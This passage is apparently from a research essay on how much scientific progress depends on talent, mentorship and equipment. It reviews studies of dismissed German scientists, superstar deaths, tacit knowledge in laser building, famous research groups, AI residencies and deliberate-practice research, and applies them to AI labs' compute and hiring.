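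The results don't show how much of the benefit came from students becoming more skilled. A famous supervisor can recommend a student to an editor or a hiring committee, which helps a career without making the student a better mathematician. Able students also moved often, many of them to Göttingen or Berlin, and after 1933 some may have gone elsewhere. Those departments' results would then have declined partly because of selection. Whatever the causes, the students who missed out on good professors were still doing worse decades later.

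### Colleagues and collaborators

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found no sign that good professors help their colleagues, even if they help their students. The data cover the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists who stayed in departments that lost colleagues published about as much afterwards as those in departments that lost nobody, even when the lost colleagues had been very good. An earlier draft, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008), reports the same for scientists who lost department colleagues in their own specialty, such as theoretical physics.

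This is compatible with the permanent decline in the departments' output, because a department that lost a star lost the star's papers and found it harder to attract other good scientists, even if the remaining scientists' work was unaffected. A later version of *Peer Effects in Science* explains that young researchers have no network outside their university yet and depend on the people around them, which is why students suffered when professors did not.

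The test might have missed some benefits of good colleagues. Scientists who stayed may have gained from having fewer rivals for posts, funds and journal space, which could have hidden a loss from having fewer people to learn from. The data also end five years after the first dismissals, so they can't show slower effects.

By contrast, Waldinger estimates in the 2008 draft that losing an average co-author reduced a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The effect came entirely from partnerships that had produced a paper in the previous four years. Scientists who lost a very good co-author also published less of their other work, so the decline was not limited to joint papers. This result deserves less weight than the others because the abstract of the published 2012 article omits it.

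Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found a similar but smaller effect in *Superstar Extinction* (2010). They identified 112 leading life scientists, mostly in the United States, who died unexpectedly while still active, and followed thousands of their co-authors. After a star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The decline was greater for those working on topics similar to the star's. Working in the same place made little difference, which fits Waldinger's finding about departments. The stars seem to have supplied ideas that nobody else could easily replace, though they may also have helped their co-authors get grants.

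These studies measure what happened to the people closest to the missing scientist, but what everyone else did matters just as much for the progress of a whole field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Many of them were newcomers, and their papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited.

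The newcomers had evidently been able to contribute earlier but had stayed away. They entered less often where the star's former collaborators still controlled funding or journals. A star may therefore be much harder for close colleagues to replace than for the field as a whole. The main weakness of this evidence is that citations measure attention. A field may cite newcomers heavily because they bring a new subject rather than because knowledge is advancing faster. Even so, the comparison gives reason not to judge a researcher's value by how much their group declines after they leave.

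### Talented teenagers and the children who never become inventors

Two further studies examine how much depends on ability and how much on opportunity. They compare people who seemed equally able, or who grew up in different places, and neither relies on a sudden outside shock.

Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) followed about 4,700 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, who can each score up to 42 points on six very hard problems. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later in their careers, and this association held even among competitors with doctorates from good universities.

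But competitors from low-income countries published about 34% fewer mathematics papers than those from rich countries with the same score, and received about 56% fewer citations. If each point adds 2.6% to a person's papers, Agarwal and Gaule's figures imply that the gap in papers is roughly equal to the effect of scoring 16 points lower. The gap in citations is roughly equal to the effect of scoring 19 points lower, which is more than the usual difference between a bronze medal and a gold.

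The scores measure skill at about 18, after years of training that some countries provide far better than others, although they are often taken as a measure of innate talent. Someone who earned a medal with little coaching may have more aptitude than someone who needed a great deal to earn the same medal. If so, the study understates how much talent poor countries lose. On the other hand, the study counts only mathematics, so a medallist who became a good engineer appears as a loss to research, even if that person preferred engineering or needed the salary.

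Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues studied a much larger group in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). They linked the patent records of 1.2 million inventors to tax records, which showed where many of them grew up and what their parents earned. Children from the richest 1% of families were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. In New York City, where school test scores were also available, differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention between children from richer and poorer families.

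Exposure to inventors seems to explain part of the rest. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, especially if they moved young. Growing up near people who invented medical devices made a child more likely to invent medical devices in particular. Girls were more likely to patent in a field if women nearby had done so, while male inventors in that field had no such effect.

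A better school or a richer neighbourhood would not easily produce such narrow effects. But families choose where to live, and parents who move to a centre of medical technology may already be interested in it. It is also unclear whether exposure gives children skill or just makes them consider invention as a career. The study supports the claim that many able people never enter research more strongly than the claim that experience determines how good researchers become. Psychologists have studied the second claim more directly.

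The two studies are consistent with large differences in ability, since Olympiad scores predicted research success years later. But they also strongly suggest that a substantial share of the people who could do research well are not doing it.

### What carries over to AI

AI chips resemble the generic equipment in the disaster study. The same chip can serve almost any research project, and laboratories can rent chips from cloud companies. If a fire destroyed one of Anthropic's data centres and suppliers had spare capacity, the company could replace it within months and would probably suffer little lasting harm, like the scientists who lost only generic equipment.

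Both studies looked at single losses, but the dispute over compute is about a lasting shortage. The bombed departments eventually got new buildings, and most of the scientists in the disaster study could buy new machines. Export controls, however, prevent Chinese laboratories from buying some chips. Neither study looked at good scientists who had to work for decades with a tenth of their rivals' equipment, which is closer to DeepSeek's position.

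Compute also enters research more directly than most generic equipment does. Once a biologist has bred the right mice, a newer freezer adds little to the results. An AI researcher with excellent code still needs chips for every experiment, and the number of chips sets how large the experiment can be. Baruffaldi and Gaessler mention a more general version of their model that allows for this:

$$R = (1-i)\,A\,K_s^{\beta}\,K_g^{\gamma}$$

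The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much output depends directly on generic equipment. They have no estimate of it for AI. If it were 0.45, which is the exponent on compute in Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips but equally good people and specialised tools would produce only about 35% as much research. In the model it would also build new specialised tools at a tenth of the speed, so it would fall further behind.

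The ratio of people to equipment has changed as well. A German university department in the 1930s presumably spent much more on salaries than on apparatus. If it divided its budget well, then by the cost-share argument, losing 10% of its scientists should hurt more than losing 10% of its facilities, as Waldinger found. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on research compute than on pay, so by the same argument, losing 10% of that compute should hurt them more than losing 10% of their researchers. Waldinger's finding that people mattered more than buildings therefore can't settle whether talent or compute is the bottleneck in AI.

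AI laboratories also have specialised equipment, such as their training code and records of failed experiments. Backups protect these from fire, but researchers who change employers lose them, which may do lasting harm to their work, as with Groysberg's star analysts. The harm may be smaller than in biology because AI methods go out of date quickly. Lab heads with older laboratories lost about half as much as those with newer ones, and Meta greatly improved its methods by rebuilding them from scratch.

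The findings about colleagues may also transfer badly to AI research, because frontier laboratories keep their best methods secret. Physicists in the 1930s published their results and discussed them in letters, so they could learn from people in other cities. Waldinger expected cheap travel and communication to make local colleagues even less important today. But researchers at frontier laboratories can discuss unpublished experiments only with people at the same company, so these colleagues may matter much more to them than local colleagues did to German physicists.

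Newcomers to frontier AI also have to get access to computing power, an obstacle that matters less in most of the life sciences. A biologist who enters a field after its star scientist dies can often bring an existing laboratory and apply for an ordinary grant. Someone who wants to pursue a new idea in frontier AI needs a share of a very large cluster, and the people who control it may favour established researchers. If a star researcher leaves an AI company, others can fill the gap only if the company gives them the chips the star was using.

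## Apprenticeship in research groups

The mathematics students Waldinger studied had worse careers when their departments lost good professors, but career records can't show what those professors passed on. Sociologists who visited laboratories found that published papers leave out much of what a beginner needs.

### What papers leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi pointed out that cyclists stay upright by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on their speed and how far they are leaning. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner. Polanyi thought experimental science was full of such skills, and that apprentices learn them, including some the master could not describe, by watching and copying the master. In Hungary, he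 had seen a new machine for blowing light bulbs go a year without making one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how this kind of knowledge spreads by studying seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new gas laser. The laser worked at ordinary air pressure, where electricity tends to jump through gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory had solved this problem with very short pulses and announced the result in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

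Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Of the 12 transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, four involved people moving for a long period. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to work and gave up.

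Some of the gaps were deliberate. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. But people also left things out because they didn't know what mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that conversation between the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

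Collins later found a much longer delay. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

These cases are good evidence that contact was necessary, at least for people who wanted to copy a device quickly. They are weaker evidence that contact is enough, because the laser builders were already physicists, and the number of visits they needed depended partly on what people in their laboratories already knew.

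### The same problem in machine learning

Software is easier to copy than a laser, because a laboratory with another's code, data and settings can repeat a training run almost exactly. But frontier companies keep most of these secret, and a newcomer wouldn't learn from even a perfect copy which change to try next. Knowledge went missing in laser building for reasons that have close counterparts in AI.

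| Why the knowledge is missing | Building lasers | Training models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts withhold it | Hosts answered questions but volunteered nothing | A company's paper omits its mix of training data |
| Learners worry about the wrong thing | A laboratory tried to machine its electrodes too precisely | A newcomer redesigns the network when cleaner data would help more |
| Showing is easier than explaining | Builders struggled to describe how to fit the parts together | An engineer recognises a failing run from its error curve |
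| Nobody knows that it matters | Builders thought one property of the transformer was insignificant | A default setting in the software happens to keep training stable |

Researchers need knowledge from experienced colleagues when they decide whether a result from small models will hold at scale. A newcomer can learn from a textbook to check whether a new method's gain shrinks from one small model to a slightly larger one, but no textbook lists the similar ideas that have already failed. Researchers rarely publish failures, so often only the people who were in the group at the time know about them.

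Deciding what counts as noise also takes experience. Two runs of the same model end with slightly different errors because each starts from different random numbers. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.004, and a new method lowers the error by 0.005 in a single comparison. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0057, so the gain could easily be chance. With four runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.0028, and the same gain looks more believable. The formula is in any statistics book, but a researcher has to know roughly how noisy a test is before choosing how many runs to do, and finding out takes compute unless a colleague already knows.

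Recognising a failed run is harder to teach in writing, though some teams have tried. In *PaLM* (2022), Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google describe about 20 sudden jumps in the error that occurred while they trained their largest model. After each jump, they restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before it and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the team fed them to the model at a different point in training, so the data alone did not cause the jumps. The remedy is now public, but the team found it by watching a training run that few others could afford.

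### How researchers say they learned taste

Some well-known AI researchers say they learned taste much as Polanyi's apprentices learned laboratory skills. Jason Wei, who helped develop a method at Google for getting models to write out their reasoning, compares research to sports or music. He recalls in *Practicing AI research* that working closely with a very successful researcher improved his choice of problems, because such people had no interest in small improvements. He also found that busy researchers were more willing to give him time if he worked with their students or staff.

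Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, thinks that talent matters but that taste is largely learned. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that needs many examples. Researchers learn to design experiments faster than they learn to choose projects, because they may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed but wait months to find out whether a project was worth doing. A mentor can help them learn faster by judging an idea before anyone has tested it. Nanda advises students to predict what their mentor will say and, when they are wrong, find out why.

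If Nanda is right, compute and mentors can partly replace each other in training researchers. More compute gives a newcomer more results to learn from, while a good mentor passes on lessons from experiments the newcomer then doesn't have to run. But successful people can't easily tell how much of their success came from practice, and we rarely hear from those who practised just as much and stayed mediocre. Wei also went out of his way to find his collaborators, which many beginners would not have done.

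### Nobel laureates and their students

In *Scientific Elite*, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman traced the careers of Americans who won Nobel prizes in science up to 1972 and interviewed 41 of them. Of 92 laureates, 48 had worked as students or junior colleagues under scientists who also won the prize. Eleven laureates from various countries had worked under the physicist Ernest Rutherford. Many of those Zuckerman interviewed said the facts they learned from their masters mattered less than the standards and ways of thinking.

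Zuckerman also found strong evidence that ambitious young scientists looked for the best masters and that the masters looked for the best students. *Identification of successful mentoring communities* (Chariker, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) notes that this usually happened before either of them had won a Nobel Prize. The students could evidently recognise outstanding scientists early, without the prize to guide them, which is itself a sign of good taste.

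Larger datasets show the same clustering but don't explain it. Chariker and colleagues found that, in an academic family tree of 57,831 scientists, the 402 laureates had more laureates among their academic relatives than other scientists did. In *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?*, Heinze, Jappe and Pithan (2019) treat links between laureate masters and apprentices as a sign that one generation passes its abilities to the next. In North America, the number of these links accounts for more than 80% of the variation in the number of prizes between five-year periods. But every link requires an apprentice who won a prize, so the two numbers would tend to rise together even if the masters had taught nothing.

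### Matching mentors who looked alike

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate training from selection. They used records on 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. They compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who didn't but had matched them until then on 11 characteristics, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. If students chose mentors by reputation, both groups should have attracted equally able students.

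Ma and colleagues counted only students of future prizewinners who graduated before their mentor won. These students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves as the other mentors' students, and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. When the researchers adjusted for other differences between the students and between the mentors, the figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The unadjusted gaps were almost the same for students who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize.

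The students also got similar first jobs, with about 5% of each group going to universities in the top rank and about 65% to the second. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the students were equally able. That evidence is weaker because the study matched supervisors on reputation, which helps students get first jobs, so the students could have got similar jobs without being equally able.

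The future prizewinners' students received fewer citations than the other students for about ten years after graduating, an average of 28 a year compared with 37, but then overtook them. They may have learned to work on harder problems that took longer to produce results. Students did best when they wrote few of their papers with their mentor and worked on different topics, so they had probably learned something more general than how to continue the mentor's research. Brian Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that students have to use a mentor's tacit knowledge to do original work.

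Training may not explain the whole gap, for two main reasons. First, the database didn't show the prizewinners' ability, but students could have learned about it by talking to people in the field and attending seminars. The best students might have picked the better of two mentors with identical records, as Zuckerman's laureates seem to have done. Second, prizes depend on nominations, and Zuckerman documented laureates nominating their former students and lobbying for them. Citations depend less on a mentor's lobbying, and the gap in citations was much smaller. Before adjustment, the future prizewinners' students had about 1.8 times the impact of the others.

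But the adjusted figures could also be too low. Ma and colleagues adjusted for the students' own citations, which good training would have increased, so they may have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure.

The stage of training may also matter. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more for success than doctoral supervisors did. People may learn more from a mentor once they know the basics, but postdoctoral mentors can also choose more accurately, because applicants already have a research record.

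### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

Two research groups show how closely training, selection and equipment can be connected. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge began in 1947 as a unit of two people, Max Perutz and John Kendrew, with money from Britain's Medical Research Council. Seventeen scientists who worked there went on to win a Nobel prize, and two others won an honour of similar standing.

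The laboratory recruited through personal contacts. Kendrew told the American biologist Salvador Luria that he was looking for new talent, and Luria recommended James Watson. Watson later recommended Robert Horvitz to Sydney Brenner. Georges Köhler impressed César Milstein when Milstein gave a talk in Basel, and then came to Cambridge. Several of these recruits already had doctorates, so the laboratory was choosing people with a research record.

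Research groups have not always chosen apprentices reliably. Kendrew turned down Michael Levitt, who then drove to Cambridge, found Perutz and persuaded him to offer a place for the following year. Levitt won a Nobel prize in 2013. Another laboratory rejected Francis Crick, who lived on family money until he found a way into research. It is impossible to say how many equally able people gave up after a rejection.

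The group had unusually good equipment, including access to computers. To work out the structure of the protein myoglobin, Kendrew's team had to turn X-ray measurements into a map of the molecule. A rough map in 1957 needed about 400 measurements, and a sharper one two years later needed nearly 10,000. The team could do these calculations because Cambridge had built EDSAC, one of the first general-purpose computers, and then a faster successor.

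Senior scientists worked alongside their juniors, and supervision often turned into collaboration. Perutz wanted people in different divisions to talk to each other, and they did, over coffee, lunch and tea in a canteen that his wife Gisela ran. Collins found that know-how spreads in a similar setting, but these scientists had the added advantage of not having to hide results from each other.

Members took these skills elsewhere. Horvitz studied the development of a tiny worm with Brenner and John Sulston, continued that work at MIT, and shared a Nobel prize with them in 2002. Sulston led Britain's part in sequencing the human genome. Milstein and Köhler found a way to make large amounts of a single antibody. Greg Winter, who had trained at the laboratory, later adapted such antibodies for use as medicines.

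### Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto

Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto did much of the research that led to modern AI. In the 2000s most computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead end, so the group attracted people who disagreed with the field or met Hinton by chance. Ilya Sutskever knocked on Hinton's office door as an undergraduate and said he would rather work in the laboratory than keep frying chips. Hinton gave him a paper on how networks learn, and Sutskever came back with an objection that Hinton later said had taken researchers years to think of. Ruslan Salakhutdinov had left research for a job in finance, but returned because of a chance meeting with Hinton.

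Sutskever's objection suggests unusual aptitude, since he had little experience at the time. But the group also had know-how that others lacked. Hinton's *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010) explains that training these networks took practical experience, and that the Toronto group had built up a good deal of it. The guide gives rules of thumb, such as how large each update to the network's weights should be relative to the weights themselves. Hinton was trying to write down what his students had been learning from him and from each other.

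In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two cheap graphics cards made for video games. Each run took five or six days. AlexNet's error rate in that year's main image-recognition contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Google paid $44 million for a company that had no products and consisted of Hinton and his students Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Among Hinton's other students, Salakhutdinov ran AI research at Apple, and Volodymyr Mnih led the work on DeepMind's system for playing Atari games.

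Krizhevsky could run a near-frontier experiment on about $1,000 of hardware, which no student can do now. Because students in the Toronto group worked with some of the most advanced networks of their day, their experience doesn't show whether talented students with a good mentor would learn as much from small models.

We also know about both groups because they succeeded. Many other laboratories had committed supervisors, able students and unfashionable ideas, and produced little. A fair test would choose groups before anyone knew how they would turn out.

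### Residencies and fellowships

AI organisations have since set up programmes that give newcomers a mentor and compute for a few months or a year. These programmes are the closest thing to a test of whether apprenticeship can produce AI researchers, because some participants have never worked in the field.

Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, started a year-long residency in 2016. It accepted 27 of more than 2,200 applicants, who helped write 21 papers in their first seven months. One resident, Barret Zoph, had a bachelor's degree and some experience in machine translation research. He and a senior colleague, Quoc Le, used a program to search for better neural network designs by training 12,800 networks, on up to 800 graphics chips at a time. Zoph later co-founded Thinking Machines. Wei, who also joined Google through the residency and without a doctorate, names Zoph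 as one of the researchers he most admires.

OpenAI's residency pays people from other fields, such as physics and mathematics, a full salary for six months and can lead to a permanent job. Anthropic's Fellows Program lasts several months and has offered about $15,000 a month per person for compute. Anthropic reports that more than 80% of the fellows in an early cohort produced papers and that more than 40% later joined the company. MATS is an independent AI safety programme through which Nanda has mentored many newcomers. It has accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants in recent rounds and reports that about 80% of its alumni work in the field.

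These results show that some people can do useful AI research within months of starting, which makes it unlikely that only a few dozen people in the world could ever do it. But they don't show that the programmes made these people good at it. Suppose that 5% of the 2,200 applicants to Google's residency would have become good researchers within a few years anyway. That is 110 people, about four times the number of places. If Google's staff were good at spotting them, nearly every resident would succeed even if the residency taught them nothing.

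Selection can be very thorough. Nanda has asked applicants to spend many hours on a small research project of their own and write it up. This is probably a sensible way to choose, but it tests the skill the programme is supposed to teach. Organisers also partly control the usual measures of success. A company can hire its own fellows, and a fellow may be credited on a paper whose main idea came from the mentor.

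### What a lottery would show

Ma and colleagues note that randomly assigning students to mentors would separate the effects of training from those of innate ability, but they consider it impossible because it might harm students' careers. A programme that rejects most of its applicants can largely avoid this problem. Staff could accept the few outstanding candidates as usual, reject those who are clearly unready, and fill the remaining places by lottery from a group they can't confidently rank, some of whom would miss out anyway.

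Because chance alone would decide who got a place, a lasting difference between winners and losers would be an effect of the programme. If both groups did equally well, the programme's earlier successes would mostly reflect good selection. If the winners did much better, many rejected applicants could presumably have become good researchers too. Large differences among the winners after similar training would suggest that aptitude also matters, though luck and prior knowledge would explain some of them.

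The trial would need more people than a single class provides. Suppose 40% of lottery winners and 25% of losers are doing good independent research three years later. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of that 15-point difference is also about 15 points, so we would learn almost nothing from the result. With 100 in each, the standard error falls to about 6.5 points. To reach that size, several programmes would have to pool their lotteries, or one would have to repeat its own for years.

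The organisers would also have to measure skill rather than reputation, because getting into a well-known programme helps a career even if the programme teaches nothing. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) found that Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed one. But *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) found that American scientists who narrowly missed a grant, and stayed in research, later wrote more influential papers than the narrow winners. Winning grants is therefore a poor measure of research quality. The AI trial should give winners and losers the same research problems, and judges should assess their choices without knowing which group each person was in.

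A lottery could also separate the effect of mentors from that of compute. Organisers could randomly assign the winners to four groups, combining close or light supervision with a large or small compute budget. If close supervision helped even those with little compute, that would support the idea that mentors pass on lessons from experiments their students never ran. If it helped only those with plenty of compute, newcomers would seem to need to run their own experiments to use the advice. Budgets like Anthropic's pay only for fairly small experiments, so a company would have to let some winners join a frontier training run to find out what people learn from one.

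## Studies of ability and practice

The closest available evidence on how people become good at difficult work comes from psychology. Psychologists have mostly studied musicians, chess players, athletes and students, whose skill is easier to measure than a scientist's. None of the main studies included AI researchers, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

### The claim that practice explains expertise

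Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argued that differences in practice largely explain why some experts are better than others. They rejected any important role for innate ability, except for height and body size in sport, but allowed that people might inherit a temperament that helps them keep up hard practice for years.

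Deliberate practice means activities that someone, usually a teacher, has designed to improve a learner's performance. The learner concentrates fully, gets prompt feedback and tries again. Ordinary work offers far fewer chances to do this. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but several hundred in three hours with a practice pitcher. An AI researcher who spends a year keeping a product running similarly gets little practice at choosing experiments.

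The main evidence came from 30 violin students in West Berlin. Professors picked ten who might become international soloists. They also named a larger number of good players, and the psychologists chose another ten from these. The last ten came from a department with lower entry standards that mostly trained music teachers. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. They also kept a diary for a week, which showed that they overestimated their current practice by about five hours a week. The size of the overestimate did not clearly differ between the groups.

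*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the Berlin study with 39 students in Cleveland. The Berlin interviewers may have known how good each student was, and could have unintentionally influenced the estimates. In Cleveland, the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know there were groups.

| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin | Cleveland |
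|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Berlin, each higher-ranked group had practised more. In Cleveland, the weakest group had also practised much less than the others, but the best violinists averaged fewer hours than the good ones. That last difference could be due to chance, since each group had only 13 members. Practice accounted for 26% of the variation in skill in Cleveland, compared with 48% in Berlin. Macnamara and Maitra suggest that the Cleveland students may have been better players overall than the Berlin students, and that practice may explain less of the variation at higher levels of skill.

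Both sides agree that practice can improve a person's performance enormously. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) mentions a student who went from remembering about 7 random digits to remembering 79 after more than 200 hours of training. The two sides disagree about why people end up at different levels. If everyone on a team practised for the same number of hours, practice might have produced nearly all their skill without explaining any of the differences between them.

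### Practice in different fields

In *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies covering 11,135 people. They measured the share of the variation in performance that practice explained. This share is the square of the correlation between practice and performance, so a correlation of 0.5 means that practice explains 25%. They later corrected some of their figures, as Hambrick and colleagues report.

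| Field | Number of results | Share explained, as first published | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 12% | 14% |

The professions are closest to AI research, but the 1% figure comes from only seven results covering 321 people. The effect of predictability may be more informative. Practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Choosing research projects seems closer to the unpredictable end.

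The figures also depended on how researchers measured practice, which explained 20% of the variation when people recalled their hours in an interview but only 5% when they or a computer kept a log. Successful people may remember practising more than they did, but logs rarely cover a whole childhood.

A study of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires comes closer to measuring aptitude. Hambrick and colleagues report that the members who became masters had needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice, a nearly eightfold range. Some of them may have spent years playing casually without trying to improve, which would make their hours less useful. But differences in the quality of practice would have to be very large to explain the whole range.

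### Ericsson's replies

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that the 2014 analysis had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, such as lectures for nurses, team training and watching sport on television. They kept only 14 results, all for people who practised alone or with individual supervision to improve a particular skill. Practice explained 29% of the variation in these results.

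They then corrected for measurement error. People remember their past practice badly, and one performance is an imperfect guide to skill, so the measured correlation understates the true one. Their calculation was

$$\frac{0.54^2}{0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.61$$

where 0.54 is the measured correlation, and 0.6 and 0.8 are the assumed reliabilities of the practice estimates and the performance measures. A reliability of 1 would mean no error. If practice really explains 61% of the variation, Ericsson's original claim is roughly right. But the result depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities. In earlier work on chess and music, Hambrick and colleagues had assumed 0.8 for the practice estimates, which would lower the figure to about 46%.

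The two sides also disagree about the definition of deliberate practice. Hambrick and colleagues quote Ericsson as sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowing learners to design it themselves. They add that he rejected several studies, including some of his own, that he had previously cited as support. Ericsson (2020) denied changing the definition and listed five criteria that he traced to the 1993 article. This disagreement may not matter much, because even in Ericsson and Harwell's 14 results, practice with a teacher's guidance predicted performance about as well as practice without it.

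Excluding ordinary work matters more for AI because most researchers learn on the job, which Ericsson and Harwell would call naive practice. None of their 14 results came from a profession. In 1993, Ericsson and colleagues also claimed less about scientists than popular versions of their theory suggest. They distinguished mastering what teachers already know from making original contributions, which nobody can teach directly. They proposed only that a scientist who puts more deliberate effort into original work is more likely to succeed at it.

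### Differences among very able children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, provides some of the best evidence that aptitude matters. Very able children all score near the top of ordinary school tests, so those tests can't tell them apart. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that the study instead used the SAT, a university entrance test for much older students, to test children of about 12. The study has since followed more than 5,000 people.

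Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) tracked 320 children whose mathematical or verbal scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000. The children went on to pursue doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, found similar success among 259 equally able children from a programme at Duke University. By age 40, 37% of this second group had doctorates and 9% held patents.

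Differences in ability predict achievement even among people who are all very able, which these comparisons with the general population don't show. In 2005, Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow studied about 2,000 people who had scored in the top 1% as children. By their early thirties, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* also reports no threshold above which more ability stops mattering. These results agree with the finding that Olympiad scores predict later mathematical research.

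A score at 12 partly reflects what a child has already learned, and a high one can lead to better teaching and a place at a better university. Even with these advantages, few of the children became academics. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* followed two groups from the top 1% for four decades, after which 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, compared with 4.3% of Makel's far more selective group. The groups differed in age and in how they were chosen, and many members must have preferred other careers, but an exceptional score is clearly not enough to make someone a scientist. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, also emphasise spatial ability and personal interests.

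### What twins reveal

*Heritability* is the share of the differences in a trait, within a particular group of people, that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have nearly the same genes, with fraternal twins, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings. The simplest formula is

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

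where each $r$ is the correlation between twins' scores. If the correlation is 0.60 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins, heritability is 50%.

Heritability describes a group under particular conditions, so it can differ greatly between groups. *Human Genomics and the Biocultural Origin of Music* reports heritability estimates of up to 57% for musical aptitude and achievement among Swedish twins. *The genetic basis of music ability* reports lower estimates for performing music outside school among American teenagers, at 38% for boys and 10% for girls. The homes they grew up in accounted for another 18% of the differences among boys and 63% among girls.

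A highly heritable trait can also depend on experience. Ericsson and colleagues give the example of height. Where everyone eats well, height depends mainly on genes, but in poorer countries, well-fed people can be as much as seven inches taller on average than undernourished people. Similarly, no child learns to read without seeing writing, but if every child gets the same teaching, the differences in reading may be mostly genetic. Genes can also affect how much experience people seek. If an inherited love of music leads one child to practise more than another, the resulting difference in skill counts towards heritability, even though practice produced it.

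Someone with a great inherited talent for interpreting AI experiments would show little sign of it until they had seen some. Giving many more people access to compute could even make research skill more heritable, because unequal opportunity would then explain less of the variation in skill.

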